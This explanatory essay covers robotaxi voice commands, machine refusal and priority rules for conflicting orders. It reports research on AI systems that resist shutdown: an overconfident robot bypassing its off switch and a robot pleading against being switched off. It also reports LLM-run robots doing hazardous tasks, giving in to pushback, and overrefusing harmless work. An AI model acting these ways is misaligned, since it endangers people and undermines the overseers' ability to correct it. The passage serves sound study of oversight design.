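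China's industry ministry also wants more physical controls. AutoTechInsight's *China plans to mandate physical controls for specific vehicle functions* lists turn signals, windows and the activation of driver assistance among the functions covered. The rule is expected to apply to new vehicles from July 2026. A driver can find a familiar switch without looking, and the software doesn't have to interpret a spoken order. Robotaxi passengers have no reason to operate the headlights, so the simplest solution is to leave headlights out of the commands they can give.

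### Words as an input to the driving

The third design uses a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and words together and produces a path or driving commands without choosing from a menu. Given one sentence, it can in principle look for the van, check whether there is room behind it and plan the stop.

Li Auto, a Chinese carmaker, began delivering a model of this kind to customers in 2025. The driver can tell the car aloud to speed up or slow down, but remains responsible and must keep watching the road.

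Tesla is working on something similar for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), its driver-assistance system, which also requires a person to watch the road. In June 2026, Elon Musk estimated that voice control would arrive in about three months, according to IT之家's *马斯克：Grok语音控制特斯拉FSD功能将在3个月左右推出* (2026). In July, an owner complained that he could not tell the car which lane or driveway to enter, and Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, replied "Working on it", according to IT之家's *特斯拉正开发Grok语音控制FSD功能，未来可像与司机对话般指挥自动驾驶* (2026). Tesla had not officially announced a release date by then.

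At that point, a driver who wanted the system to take a different turn could sometimes influence its choice by switching on the turn signal early. IT之家 expects drivers to be able to tell the car to turn left at the next stop sign, or to park away from other cars at Costco. Neither request would fit in a short menu. Owners most often want to give such instructions for parking, because the navigation system has their address but no record of which of two driveways is theirs.

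IT之家 suggests that robotaxi passengers could eventually use the same feature to add stops or choose the building where they get out. A record of successful use in owners' cars would not show that the feature is safe in robotaxis, because an attentive driver can brake if the system misunderstands, and a robotaxi has no human driver.

Training a driving model to follow words is hard because, in ordinary recordings, the instruction usually matches what the driver would have done anyway. If a recording pairs "stop" with a red light, a model can learn to stop for the light and ignore the word, and it will still score well.

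Renz, Chen, Arani and colleagues (2025) built *SimLingo*, a camera-only model that drives in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. For each traffic scene, they generated several alternative paths and paired each with an instruction, such as to go faster, change lane or drive towards a particular object. The images were the same for every path, so the model could produce the right one only by using the instruction.

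Some of those instructions were deliberately dangerous. The researchers labelled which paths were safe and trained the model in two modes. In one, it plans whatever the instruction describes, which tests whether it has understood. In the other, it should follow safe instructions and reject unsafe ones. Using both modes is a good way to distinguish refusal from misunderstanding, because a car that doesn't drive towards a pedestrian when told to may have refused the instruction or failed to understand it.

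SimLingo also drove well, with the best results at the time on Bench2Drive, a driving test in the simulator. But the instructions it received were written and fairly clear. A simulator test with such instructions leaves out mumbling, half-finished sentences and two passengers talking at once, so it covers only the middle rows of the table of steps.

Engineers can list everything a spoken order could cause if it only selects from a fixed menu of actions, but not if the passenger's words go directly into the driving model. A phrase such as "we're in a hurry" might then make the car leave smaller gaps in traffic, even though nobody intended it as an order. A company that uses direct language input should have separate software check every planned path for speed, clearance and traffic law. That software should not receive the passenger's words, so that no phrasing can loosen the check.

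| Design | What happens to "pull in behind that van" | What a misunderstanding can do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk and cabin settings only | The assistant explains that it can't drive and points to a button | Change the cabin, or delay somebody who needs to stop | Waymo's draft assistant |
| Fixed menu of requests | It becomes a request to pull over, without the van | Trigger the wrong item on the menu | Pull-over requests in Waymo's Ojai; Grok's navigation |
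| Words as a direct input | The driving model looks for the van and plans a stop behind it | Change any part of the driving | Li Auto's driving model; Tesla's planned voice control |

For a robotaxi today, the fixed menu is the best choice. It could also work fairly well for the van if the driving system supplied the options. The car could find two or three safe places to stop and show them on the screen, and the passenger could say "the second one". She would get most of what she wanted, but could only select a place that the car had already checked.

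### When to request confirmation

If the car needs one second to process a spoken order, two to ask for confirmation and one to hear the answer, the exchange takes four seconds. In that time the car travels about 45 metres at 25 mph, which may be enough to pass the van, and about 116 metres at 65 mph.

As a rough rule, the car should confirm a spoken order before acting on it when p × H is greater than D. Here p is the chance that the car has misunderstood, H is the harm of acting on the misunderstanding, and D is the harm of waiting for an answer. For simplicity, the rule assumes that the passenger always catches the mistake when asked.

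Suppose there is a 5% chance that the car has misheard a new destination, and that going to the wrong place would waste 20 minutes. The expected loss is one minute, far more than the four seconds it takes to confirm the destination. The car should therefore ask, and it can usually keep driving while it does so.

The car has even more reason to confirm a command to turn off the headlights. If the driver meant the reading light, asking first leaves it on for another four seconds, which harms nobody, but turning off the headlights by mistake can cause a crash. Even a tiny chance of error therefore justifies asking. In a moving car, refusing is better still, since a tired driver may say "yes" without thinking.

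When a passenger asks to stop, however, the car should act first and let her cancel afterwards. A mistaken pull-over does little harm, but four seconds of conversation could make things worse if she can smell burning. If nobody is close behind, slowing down a little while the car works out the details also keeps more stopping places within reach.

Waymo's draft prompt describes a slower sequence for its on-screen button, in which the passenger taps "Pull over", taps again to confirm, and can still cancel afterwards. The second tap adds little protection because the passenger can cancel an accidental press anyway.

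The wording of a question affects how well it catches mistakes. Under Waymo's draft, when speech was unclear, the assistant was to guess and then confirm, such as by asking whether the rider's request was about music. Elsewhere, the draft prohibited guessing if a request could match several tools, and required a question that offered the likely options, such as pausing the music or skipping the song. The second approach is safer for driving because people often agree to a yes-or-no question out of habit, while a choice such as "the white van or the blue one?" requires the passenger to think briefly before answering.

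A confirmation question should also name the consequence. The people in the Z20 would probably have said no to "Turn off the headlights?", but "Turn off the lights?" sounds like what they had just requested. A car should ask only when a mistake matters, because people who repeatedly have to confirm minor settings such as fan speed will stop listening.

If passengers don't answer when the car asks them to confirm an order, it should default to whichever choice is easier to undo. If nobody confirms a new destination, the car should keep to the old one. If someone asks the car to stop and then nobody responds, it should continue stopping, because the person who asked may no longer be able to speak.

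## When and how a machine should refuse an order

A car that understands the order "pull in behind that van" must still decide whether to obey it. The van may be stopped in a bus stop, or the person giving the order may be a stranger outside the car. Much of the research on this question concerns robots in homes and laboratories, where people give a wider range of orders than they give a car.

### Five conditions for accepting an order

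Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, list five conditions that an order should meet before a robot accepts it:

1. The robot knows how to do the task.
2. It is physically able to do it.
3. It can do it now, given its other work.
4. The speaker's role obliges the robot to obey.
5. The task breaks no norm, such as the rule against causing harm.

They wrote the last two as logical rules. A robot adopts a goal only if it is obligated to someone to do so and nothing permits it to leave the task undone. It has that permission if the task might harm anyone, including the robot itself. A supervisor may order ordinary tasks, but only an administrator may order tasks on a reserved list.

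Briggs and Scheutz tested the rules on Nao, a small humanoid robot, as it stood at the edge of a drop. A person told it to walk forward. Its sonar detected no surface ahead, so it refused and gave that reason. The person repeated the order, and the robot replied that walking forward was unsafe. The person then said "I will catch you", and the robot obeyed the next order to walk forward.

The robot gave its reason for refusing, so the person knew which fact to supply. But the robot could not check the person's promise. A false promise would have damaged a robot, whereas a car that accepted a similar promise about a pedestrian might kill someone.

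Suppose a household robot gets the same orders from its owner, a dinner guest, a six-year-old and a remote worker at the company that made it. The first three conditions have the same result for all four people. If the robot has a flat battery or is holding a pan of hot oil, it can't unlock the door for anybody. The other two lead to different answers, and those below are one reasonable set.

| Order | Owner | Guest | Child | Remote worker |
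|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Fetch the kitchen scissors" | Obey | Obey | Offer blunt scissors or call a parent | Obey if the owner has approved the task |
| "Unlock the front door" | Obey | Let the guest out, but ask the owner before letting anyone in | Call a parent, unless there is a fire | Refuse unless the owner has approved it |
| "Pour the bleach into the acid descaler" | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
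| "Stop" | Obey | Obey | Obey | Obey |

The speaker's role almost completely determines the second row and has no effect on the last two. Mixing bleach and acid gives off chlorine gas no matter who orders it. The remote worker has the narrowest role because the owner consents to each session for particular chores.

A robot can also correctly recognise someone's authority to give an order and still carry it out wrongly. In *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*, Briggs, Williams and colleagues imagine a contractor who asks a robot for one more floor plank, and the robot rips it from the neighbour's fence. The contractor was entitled to order a plank, but that did not authorise the robot to take someone else's. Similarly, a passenger's authority to choose the destination doesn't permit the car to drive across a pavement to reach it.

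### The formal case for some disobedience

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, assume that a person and a robot share a goal, but only the person knows exactly what she values. She gives orders, sometimes mistaken ones, and the robot learns her preferences from them. In their model, the probability that she orders an action *a* depends on its value to her, Q(*a*):

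P(order *a*) ∝ exp(Q(*a*)/β)

She nearly always orders the best action when β is close to zero, and her orders are random when β is very large. She makes serious mistakes less often than trivial ones.

Milli and colleagues compare a robot that follows a person's every order with one that infers her likely preferences from all her orders so far and picks the action that suits them best. If its model is correct, the second robot does at least as well on average, and the two do equally well only if she never makes a mistake. The second robot can do better only by sometimes disobeying her.

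For example, suppose the owner prefers either decaffeinated or regular coffee in the evening. The robot starts with no idea which, and she orders the one she prefers 80% of the time. She orders decaf three evenings running, then regular. The probability of that sequence is:

- If she prefers decaf: 0.8³ × 0.2 = 0.1024
- If she prefers regular: 0.2³ × 0.8 = 0.0064

The odds are 16 to 1, so there is a 94% chance that she prefers decaf. If the right coffee is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, obeying tonight's order is worth 0.06 on average and disobeying it is worth 0.94.

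Most owners would return that robot. Perhaps she wanted regular coffee for a visiting friend. The robot's model didn't account for visitors, so it treated a deliberate order as a mistake. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, a robot whose model left out things the person cared about obeyed too rarely, and could do worse than one that obeyed every order. Adding irrelevant factors to the model was much less harmful, because the robot then obeyed more often and still did better than one that always obeyed.

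They therefore suggest a trial period in which the robot obeys every order and checks whether its model can explain each one individually. If the model often can't, the robot should keep obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

The model leaves out an easy alternative, which is to ask "Regular tonight?" It also includes only one person. Its case for disobeying people is that doing so can serve them better, which is a weak ground for a robotaxi to refuse anything. Danger to somebody else is a stronger ground, because a car can refuse to drive at a cyclist without working out what its passenger truly wants.

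### The formal case for accepting shutdown

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a robot three choices. It can act at once and bypass its off switch, propose the action and wait while a person decides whether to switch it off, or switch itself off. The person knows the action's value to her, which may be positive or negative, but the robot does not. Switching off has a value of zero.

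If she stops bad actions and allows good ones, waiting is never worse than the other two choices. It is better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad, because her decision shows which it is.

Suppose a robot is about to clear the papers off its owner's desk. Doing so has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to her and a 20% chance of destroying something important, which would be worth −20.

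- Act at once: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4
- Switch off: 0
- Propose and wait: 0.8 × 10 = 8

Waiting is worth 4 more than acting, since the owner prevents the bad outcome.

People also press the switch by mistake, or fail to press it. If the owner decides wrongly a fraction *e* of the time, waiting is worth 8 − 12*e*, which is better than acting only if she is wrong less than one time in three. (This is simpler than the paper's version, in which she makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake.)

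An overconfident robot is much harder to correct. If the robot puts the chance of destroying something at 1% instead of 20%, it estimates that acting at once is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*. It would therefore bypass an owner whom it expected to be wrong more than about 2% of the time. Its mistake about the papers gives it a reason to avoid the person who could correct that mistake, even though she is as reliable as before.

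Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot can also be too uncertain. If it has more uncertainty than the evidence justifies, it is less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. They also note that the person at the switch is the only source of information in their model. A robot with another source might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

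The safest conclusion for an engineer is that the robot should not decide whether it can be switched off. An off switch that the robot's software cannot disable works even when the robot misjudges its owner.

Their exception is a toddler alone in a driverless car, who should not have a big red off switch. That exception is right for a switch that cuts the power, but not for a button for requesting that the car pull over.

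### Refusing to go and refusing to stop

Refusing an order needs less justification than acting against it, because refusing normally leaves things as they were and gives people time to find another way. A robot that declines to pour bleach into descaler leaves its owner free to pour it himself. To justify grabbing the bottle from him, the robot would have to be right that he was about to pour, and that a struggle over an open bottle of bleach is safer than leaving it in his hand.

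*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot guide dog whose blind owner orders it to cross on a green pedestrian light. The robot stays put because a driver is running the red light. If it has misjudged the car, the owner loses a few seconds.

Wrongly refusing to stop is much worse, because the machine keeps doing whatever alarmed the person. It also removes the control people need when the machine's judgement has failed, including its judgement about which orders to refuse.

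Stopping immediately can also be dangerous. A robot lifting an old man out of bed should not let go of him because somebody shouts "stop", and a car should not stop on a railway crossing. Each machine should finish the few seconds of movement that make stopping safe, and announce that it is doing so. It should delay a stop even that long only if it has strong evidence of immediate physical harm.

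### Other answers than no

A flat refusal is only one of the responses open to a machine.

| Response | Household example | When it suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline | The robot won't mix bleach and acid | Serious harm is likely | The person does it by hand, unaware of the danger |
| Delay | It waits for a toddler to leave the doorway before carrying soup through | The danger will pass | The wait looks like a fault |
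| Ask | "Which of these coats is for the charity shop?" | The speaker knows something the robot doesn't | A harmful order seems open to negotiation |
| Offer a substitute | It puts a knife in a drawer instead of the toy box | The purpose is fine but the method isn't | The substitute misses the purpose |
| Comply in part | It clears the table but leaves the medicines | The safe part is separable | The person assumes the whole job is done |
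| Stop and call a person | It smells gas and rings the owner | The robot can't judge the situation | Nobody answers |

Briggs and colleagues advise against a machine asking for clarification when an order is plainly wrong, because the question can influence the speaker and bystanders for the worse. They also warn against appearing to accept an order and then not carrying it out, because this deceives people about what the machine will do, and they may stop trusting it when they find out.

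### How people react

Some people give way when a robot objects to an order. In an experiment that Briggs and colleagues describe, participants told a Nao robot to knock down towers of coloured cans, including one it had apparently just built. A hidden experimenter controlled the robot, making it protest when told to knock down that tower and eventually show distress. The robot would obey after three repeated requests, but roughly a third to a half of the participants ended the task before then.

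The wording of a refusal also matters. Briggs and colleagues showed 58 people videos of a robot teaching two players the game Battleship. When one player left the room, the other asked the robot for a hint or asked it to look for money in the absent player's wallet. The robot either questioned whether the player should be asking or told the player that the request was wrong. Viewers found the rebuke much too harsh for the hint request, and it made the robot clearly less likeable. There was weaker evidence that the question was too mild for the wallet request. A passenger who asks for an illegal turn on an empty street probably needs only a short reason and the next legal turn.

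Protests against being switched off are more worrying. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants* (2018), Horstmann, Bock and colleagues had 85 people, nearly all students, spend about ten minutes with a Nao robot. A loudspeaker voice then told each of them that they could switch it off if they liked. For about half, the robot begged them not to and said it was scared.

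Of the 43 people who heard the plea, 13 left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who did not hear it. Those who tried to switch it off took an average of 10 seconds after a plea and 4.7 seconds without one. A car at 35 mph travels more than 80 metres in those extra 5.3 seconds. People would probably hesitate less in an emergency, since the participants had a free choice and faced no danger. But a designer gains nothing by risking the delay, so a machine should never plead for itself, though it may warn of a danger such as hot oil it is holding.

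### Whether robots run by language models refuse

Engineers can read the explicit rules that Briggs and Scheutz wrote. A robot that runs on a general-purpose AI model has no such list, and companies rely partly on the model's training to make it refuse. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that robots rejected only 5–10% of hazardous instructions in SafeAgentBench, a 2024 test with 750 simulated household tasks. Two tests from late 2026 show that newer models often refuse in conversation but not when they control a robot.

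Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, gave seven leading models five harmful orders. Most sounded ordinary, such as an order to put a can on a burner when the can held compressed air. When a user named the objects and asked for written instructions, the models refused 73% of the time. When the models controlled a simulated two-armed robot, they refused 18–25% of the time, depending on how they controlled it. Naming the objects for them made no real difference.

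The researchers then tested models on a physical robot. Six models that controlled the position of its grippers refused 18% of 612 trials, and three that controlled its joint angles refused 41% of 252. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had refused every written request, refused none of its trials on the robot.

The models had often misidentified the object. But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 read the labels on the ammonia and the bleach in 21 of 22 trials with gripper control, and tried to pour them together in 18 of those. No model mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability in the 174 runs where it complied with the burner order, although the same models cited these dangers in writing. The models received only five orders, each in one wording, so the exact percentages matter less than the size of the drop.

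*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) gave six models harmless-sounding orders in 11 laboratory and kitchen scenes that each contained a hazard. Each scene came in several forms, from a question in chat to control of a simulated arm. The models took the dangerous action in 14% of cases in chat and 47% with the arm. The three models whose weights anyone can download accounted for the increase, and one of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, went from 2% to 80%.

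The three closed models, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, showed no measurable increase. Sun and colleagues, however, found that every model, including GPT-6 Astra, which was in both tests, refused less when it controlled a robot. The tests used different scenes, controls and background information, so it is hard to say why the results differ. A company should not assume that a model that passed one test would pass the other.

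In 73% of the dangerous episodes, the model had flagged the hazard before acting. Better hazard recognition would therefore not prevent most of these failures. Alt suggests a separate monitor that checks each action, much as a car's planning software should check a path without taking the passenger's words as input.

Alt also had the operator push back when a model refused. With robot control, 22% of refusals then ended in the dangerous action, about twice the rate in chat. Three quarters of all reversals came after the operator's first reply, which only offered reassurance. DeepSeek's model, for example, refused to put a *Salmonella* culture in a fridge meant for reagents, then put it there after the operator said the fridge was fine. "I will catch you" at least addressed the danger Nao had named. Alt proposes requiring an override to acknowledge the specific hazard and setting rules on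 who may give one.

Refusing more often is not enough to make a model good at deciding when and how to refuse. The two OpenAI models never gave in to pushback, but they left 20% and 28% of the harmless tasks unfinished when controlling a robot. When a scene offered a safe way to do a risky task, they declined or asked a question 84% of the time. Claude Fable 5.2 found the safe way more often, in 53% of cases, but it sometimes gave in to pushback in scenes where no safe way existed.

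### Who gets the last word

People who object to machine refusal have a good case. The company will usually write the grounds for refusing, so an owner whose robot won't fetch a second beer has lost some control over their home to people they never met. A wrong refusal can also do harm, for example if a robot won't unlock the door for a neighbour coming to help after a fall. This worry is more than theoretical, because there is evidence that models leave harmless tasks unfinished.

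A machine that always obeys can be used by anyone who speaks to it. A burglar could tell it to open the door, and a stranger could tell it to follow him down the street. Checking the speaker's role would stop both, but an owner would pass that check and could still order a robot to lock an elderly parent in a bedroom. Only a limit on what the robot may do to other people would prevent that.

Slavkovik and colleagues sensibly divide safety refusals by who or what they protect. A user may override a refusal that protects only the user, but not one that protects other people. If the refusal protects the machine, the user may override it only in an emergency, which raises the question of who owns the machine. An adult could therefore insist that a household robot bring a ladder after hearing its warning that the ladder is too wobbly, but not that it put the ladder across a neighbour's fire exit.

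They would also let users who understand the violation and accept liability override refusals based on law. Their example is a passenger who forces a robot taxi to make an illegal U-turn on the way to hospital. This goes too far for a car, because almost every driving risk falls partly on people outside it. A robotaxi passenger should therefore be able to override very few refusals. The main exception is a warning not to get out of a stopped car.

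## Ranking the sources of command and writing the rules

A vehicle that has good reasons to refuse a single order still needs a way to choose between conflicting orders. A passenger may tell a robotaxi to continue while a remote assistant proposes a detour and a police officer waves it back. Each could be acting reasonably on what they can see.

### Three schemes

The simplest scheme is to rank people and have the car obey whoever ranks highest. A company might put emergency officials first, followed by remote staff, passengers and bystanders. Staff can learn the ranking quickly, and the car correctly stops for an officer even when its passenger is in a hurry. The scheme fails when somebody gives an order outside their role. A remote assistant could cancel a choking passenger's request to pull over, and an officer directing traffic could choose the passenger's destination.

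Ranking the sources separately for each kind of instruction avoids this. The passenger ranks first on the destination, and an official ranks first on whether a street is open. For a request to stop, it hardly matters who asks. But the company has to sort every order into a kind, and some orders fit several. A passenger who shouts "get me out of here" as a crowd closes in might want the vehicle to change destination, drive away quickly or open the door.

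Under a filter, the ADS discards every requested action that it judges unsafe or unlawful, then carries out the highest-ranked request that remains. If none remains, it seeks a minimal risk condition. The companies that wrote to Senator Markey described something like this for their remote staff. Motional wrote that its cars check their surroundings again when they carry out a manoeuvre, which matters because the street may have changed since the assistant approved it. None of the companies explained in their letters how the car would rank an assistant against a passenger or a police officer.

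### The filter in symbols

Suppose *x* is the ADS's model of the scene and *O* is the set of actions that people have requested. *S*(*x*) contains the actions whose estimated chance of causing serious harm is no higher than a limit θ, and *L*(*x*) contains the lawful ones. Each requested action *a* has a rank *r*(*a*), which comes from the person who requested it. The requests still open to the car are:

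*C* = *O* ∩ *S*(*x*) ∩ *L*(*x*)

The car carries out the action in *C* with the highest *r*(*a*). If *C* is empty, it carries out *m*, its manoeuvre to a minimal risk condition.

Under this scheme, no one, whatever their rank, can make the car do something it judges dangerous. But the filter can still lead to a bad choice. Suppose an officer waves the car back from a junction, an assistant has proposed a path to the left, and a cyclist has stopped behind the car. Reversing is unsafe, so the filter deletes the officer's order and moves on to the next request, and the car drives left, past the officer. It should have waited for the cyclist to move, because an order the car cannot carry out is still evidence of what the officer wants to prevent.

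A fixed limit on risk can leave a car with the more dangerous option when every option exceeds the limit. Suppose a car has broken down in a motorway lane, and the limit, θ, is a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious harm. Creeping to the shoulder carries a 1 in 5,000 chance, so the filter rejects it. The car then stays where it is by default, which carries a 1 in 1,000 chance, five times as high.

Lawfulness depends on who gives the order, which *L*(*x*) leaves out. Crossing a red light is lawful if an officer directs it but not if a passenger requests it. Near the limit, tiny changes in the risk estimate can also make the car start and stop repeatedly, so once it has begun a manoeuvre, it should need a clear rise in risk before abandoning it. The whole filter depends on *x*, so a wrong factual answer can let a dangerous action through, as in Austin.

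Better ranking can't fix a wrong *x*, but the other problems have fairly simple repairs. Orders that forbid something can go into a separate set, *F*, which the car removes from its choices whatever else people have requested. If *i* is the person who gave the order, the requests open to the car become:

*C* = (*O* ∩ *S*(*x*) ∩ *L*(*x*, *i*)) − *F*

An officer's wave to go back would put every path past the officer into *F*. If *C* is empty, the car should take the least risky action outside *F*, which need not be stopping. If everything outside *F* is too dangerous, the car may break the ban, but only as far as necessary to get out of danger.

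### The pilot and the dispatcher

In US aviation law, eCFR's *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* makes the pilot "directly responsible for" the aircraft's operation and "the final authority" on it. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may break the rules to deal with it. The pilots' association AOPA compares this authority to that of ships' captains in the days of sail. On an airline flight, the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) gives the captain authority "without limitation" over the other crew members.

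This works because the person who decides is also accountable for the decision. A robotaxi has no such person aboard. A company can still copy the emergency power, which applies only when the danger is immediate.

In his questions to Waymo, Markey compared the company's remote assistants to aircraft dispatchers. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations and a former naval aviator, rejected the comparison in Waymo's letter. He wrote that a dispatcher follows a flight's progress, weather and mechanical condition throughout the journey, whereas Waymo's assistants answer one request and return to a pool. Interiano, by contrast, likened Aurora's specialists to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers.

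McNamara is right about the difference, but it is a poor argument for lighter rules. A dispatcher may have hours of context and advises a captain who can judge the advice, while a remote assistant has a few seconds of context and advises a system that may be unable to check the answer. Aurora's comparison has the same weakness, since a truck driver who hears that a road is open can still recognise a flooded underpass.

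### The collision over Überlingen

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which tracks nearby aircraft and, when a collision is close, tells the pilots to climb or descend. On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were flying at the same height towards the same point near Überlingen, in southern Germany. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, reconstructs what happened:

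1. A controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend, 43 seconds before the collision.
2. Seven seconds later, TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.
3. The Boeing's captain followed the alert. The Tupolev's crew kept descending, although the co-pilot questioned this twice.
4. The Boeing's crew reported their descent 23 seconds after the alert, but the controller did not take it in. He was working at two stations and dealing with another aircraft.
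5. The aircraft collided, and all 71 people aboard them died.

The two crews used different rankings. The Tupolev's operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions, while the Boeing's crew put TCAS first. BFU found the international and national rules incomplete and "partially contradictory". If both crews had put TCAS first, the aircraft would have moved apart.

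Three months after the accident, BFU recommended that pilots follow a TCAS order even if a controller instructs otherwise. The UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* now requires this unless following the order would endanger the aircraft. (ACAS is the general name for such systems, and a resolution advisory is an order to manoeuvre.) The pilot must change course no more than necessary, tell the controller as soon as workload permits, and promptly return to the controller's instructions once the danger has passed. The controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports "clear of conflict".

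TCAS outranks the controller only once it orders a manoeuvre. Until then, according to *ACAS Bulletin 22*, pilots must obey the controller, even if they have had a warning of nearby traffic or can see the other aircraft on their display. The ranking therefore depends on the kind of instruction. It makes sense to put TCAS's orders first because it updates the aircraft's relative positions much faster than even the best radar can for a controller, as SKYbrary's *ATC Avoiding Instructions Opposite to TCAS RA* (2023) explains. A robotaxi's ADS has a similar advantage over a remote assistant in the last few seconds before a collision, but not in recognising whether a street has flooded.

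Once an aircraft leaves its cleared path to follow a TCAS order, the controller is no longer responsible for separating it from any aircraft that the manoeuvre affects. The controller becomes responsible again only after acknowledging that the pilot is back on the cleared path or returning to it with new instructions. A robotaxi company could require a similar acknowledgement before a remote driver gives control back to the ADS, so that one of them is always driving.

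Writing down a priority does not guarantee that people will follow it. The aviation journalist Learmount describes a later case in which a Boeing 767 pilot ignored the aircraft's own system, which had ordered him to descend, and climbed as the controller had instructed. An Airbus A319 was also climbing, as its system had ordered. The aircraft passed 400 feet apart vertically and half a kilometre apart horizontally. Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, has also warned that crews could read some manuals as permission to disregard an order because of what they see through the window. An exception for "safety" therefore needs to specify who judges the danger and on what evidence.

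Unlike an ADS veto, TCAS chooses complementary manoeuvres for two aircraft, so one climbs while the other descends. A robotaxi cannot coordinate with a cyclist this way. TCAS also leaves the flying to a pilot, who remains responsible under the UK CAA's *SERA.3201 General* for taking whatever action best avoids a collision. In a robotaxi, the ADS both detects the danger and carries out the manoeuvre, so no crew can question the order as the Tupolev's could.

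Still, the conflict between the two crews' rankings is a strong argument for common rules across robotaxi companies. If the same officer's gesture makes one company's cars reverse and another's creep forward, two cars may collide even though each is following its own company's rules.

### Limits built into an Airbus

On modern Airbus aircraft, computers process the pilot's control inputs before they reach the control surfaces. In their usual mode, called normal law, these computers enforce several limits (Airbus, 2023). One prevents the wing from meeting the air at so steep an angle that it stalls and loses lift.

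In this case a filter makes it easier for the pilot to act. Airbus (2023), in separate guidance, advises pilots who suddenly need to avoid something to pull the stick fully back if necessary and rely on the protection, so they don't have to work out how hard they can pull. A passenger's stop button can work the same way, because she can press it without worrying that the car will brake in front of a lorry.

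The aircraft can also revert to a mode without this protection. A stall warning may mean that it has, so Airbus tells crews to begin the stall recovery procedure immediately. A robotaxi has no trained crew to take over when its filter fails. If a fault disables the checks on an assistant's proposed path, the car should stop accepting proposed paths and display the reason on the assistant's screen.

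The limits are also easier to define on an aircraft. Computers can measure the angle of the wing and compare it with a set limit. The filter in a car has to predict whether a cyclist is about to turn, and it may be wrong about both what the cyclist will do and how dangerous it is.

### The ship's master

The international safety convention for ships, SOLAS, bars a merchant ship's owner, charterer and operating company from preventing a decision that the master (the captain) judges necessary for safety at sea. The International Safety Management Code also requires the company to state in its procedures that the master has overriding authority over safety and pollution.

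These rules protect the master from commercial pressure. The master may wait for a storm to pass even if the owner wants the cargo in port by Friday. A robotaxi's safety stops need the same protection. Neither the software that assigns rides nor a manager worried about waiting times should be able to release a car from a safety stop.

The comparison fails because a master is a person on the ship, with a professional certificate and their own life at risk. The company that earns the fares writes the ADS and sets its limit on risk, so giving the ADS "overriding authority" would give that company the final say. The people who set θ and approve changes to the rules should not report to the people who run the ride service, and a regulator should be able to inspect both.

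### Priority orders for AI models

AI developers face a similar problem with models that take orders from several parties. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, assigns instructions to levels:

1. Root rules, which nobody can override in a conversation
2. System rules from OpenAI
3. Instructions from developers, who build products on the model
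4. Instructions from users
5. Guidelines, which the context alone can override
6. Material with no authority, such as web pages and quoted text

A higher level overrides a lower one, and a later instruction replaces an earlier one at the same level. OpenAI explains that it keeps the fixed rules fairly few and puts a larger number of defaults below them. A car company could do the same, with "never drive at a person" as a fixed rule and "drop the passenger on the side nearest the station" as a default that she can change.

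OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced on 29 October 2026 a revision organised around five values. OpenAI wants its models to use judgement where instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Under the revision, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

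In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged, but welcomed a new section that requires models to support oversight, correction and attempts to shut them down. Another addition bars a model from getting round a restriction by delegating the forbidden work, and a car needs that rule too. If an officer has closed a street to a robotaxi, the ADS should not ask an assistant a question without mentioning the officer and then treat the answer as permission to enter.

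The order would need changes to work in a car. A police officer is neither the developer nor the user, and a raised hand reaches the model as an image. Under the 2025 rules, a model should ignore instructions in images unless a higher-level instruction gives them authority. This default helps guard against a prankster's sign reading "all robotaxis turn left", but the company would have to write an explicit exception for officers and road workers.

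Letting the latest instruction override earlier ones is also risky with several people aboard, because one passenger could cancel another's request to stop by speaking last. When two root rules conflict, OpenAI's 2025 default is inaction. A chatbot can decline to answer, but a car at 65 mph keeps moving even if its software does nothing, so a designer has to specify a physical action for each situation.

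### Protective orders from anyone

The rule "accept protective orders from anyone, demand authority for the rest" is simple and has clear benefits, but it works poorly in at least three situations. It lets a stranger stop a car that is about to hit a child, but not send it across town. Ten thousand false stops of 30 seconds each would waste about 83 hours of passengers' time, which is acceptable if one genuine warning prevents a serious injury.

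Suppose a woman on the shoulder of a freeway waves both arms at a robotaxi doing 65 mph. She may be warning of a crash round the bend, so the car should respond, but stopping in its lane might cause another crash. Slowing to 45 mph for the next half mile would add about 12 seconds to the trip and roughly halve the car's kinetic energy. The car can then stop if it detects the crash, or pull over if she was trying to warn the passenger about smoke from a wheel. The ADS should treat her signal as a reason for caution and choose the manoeuvre itself.

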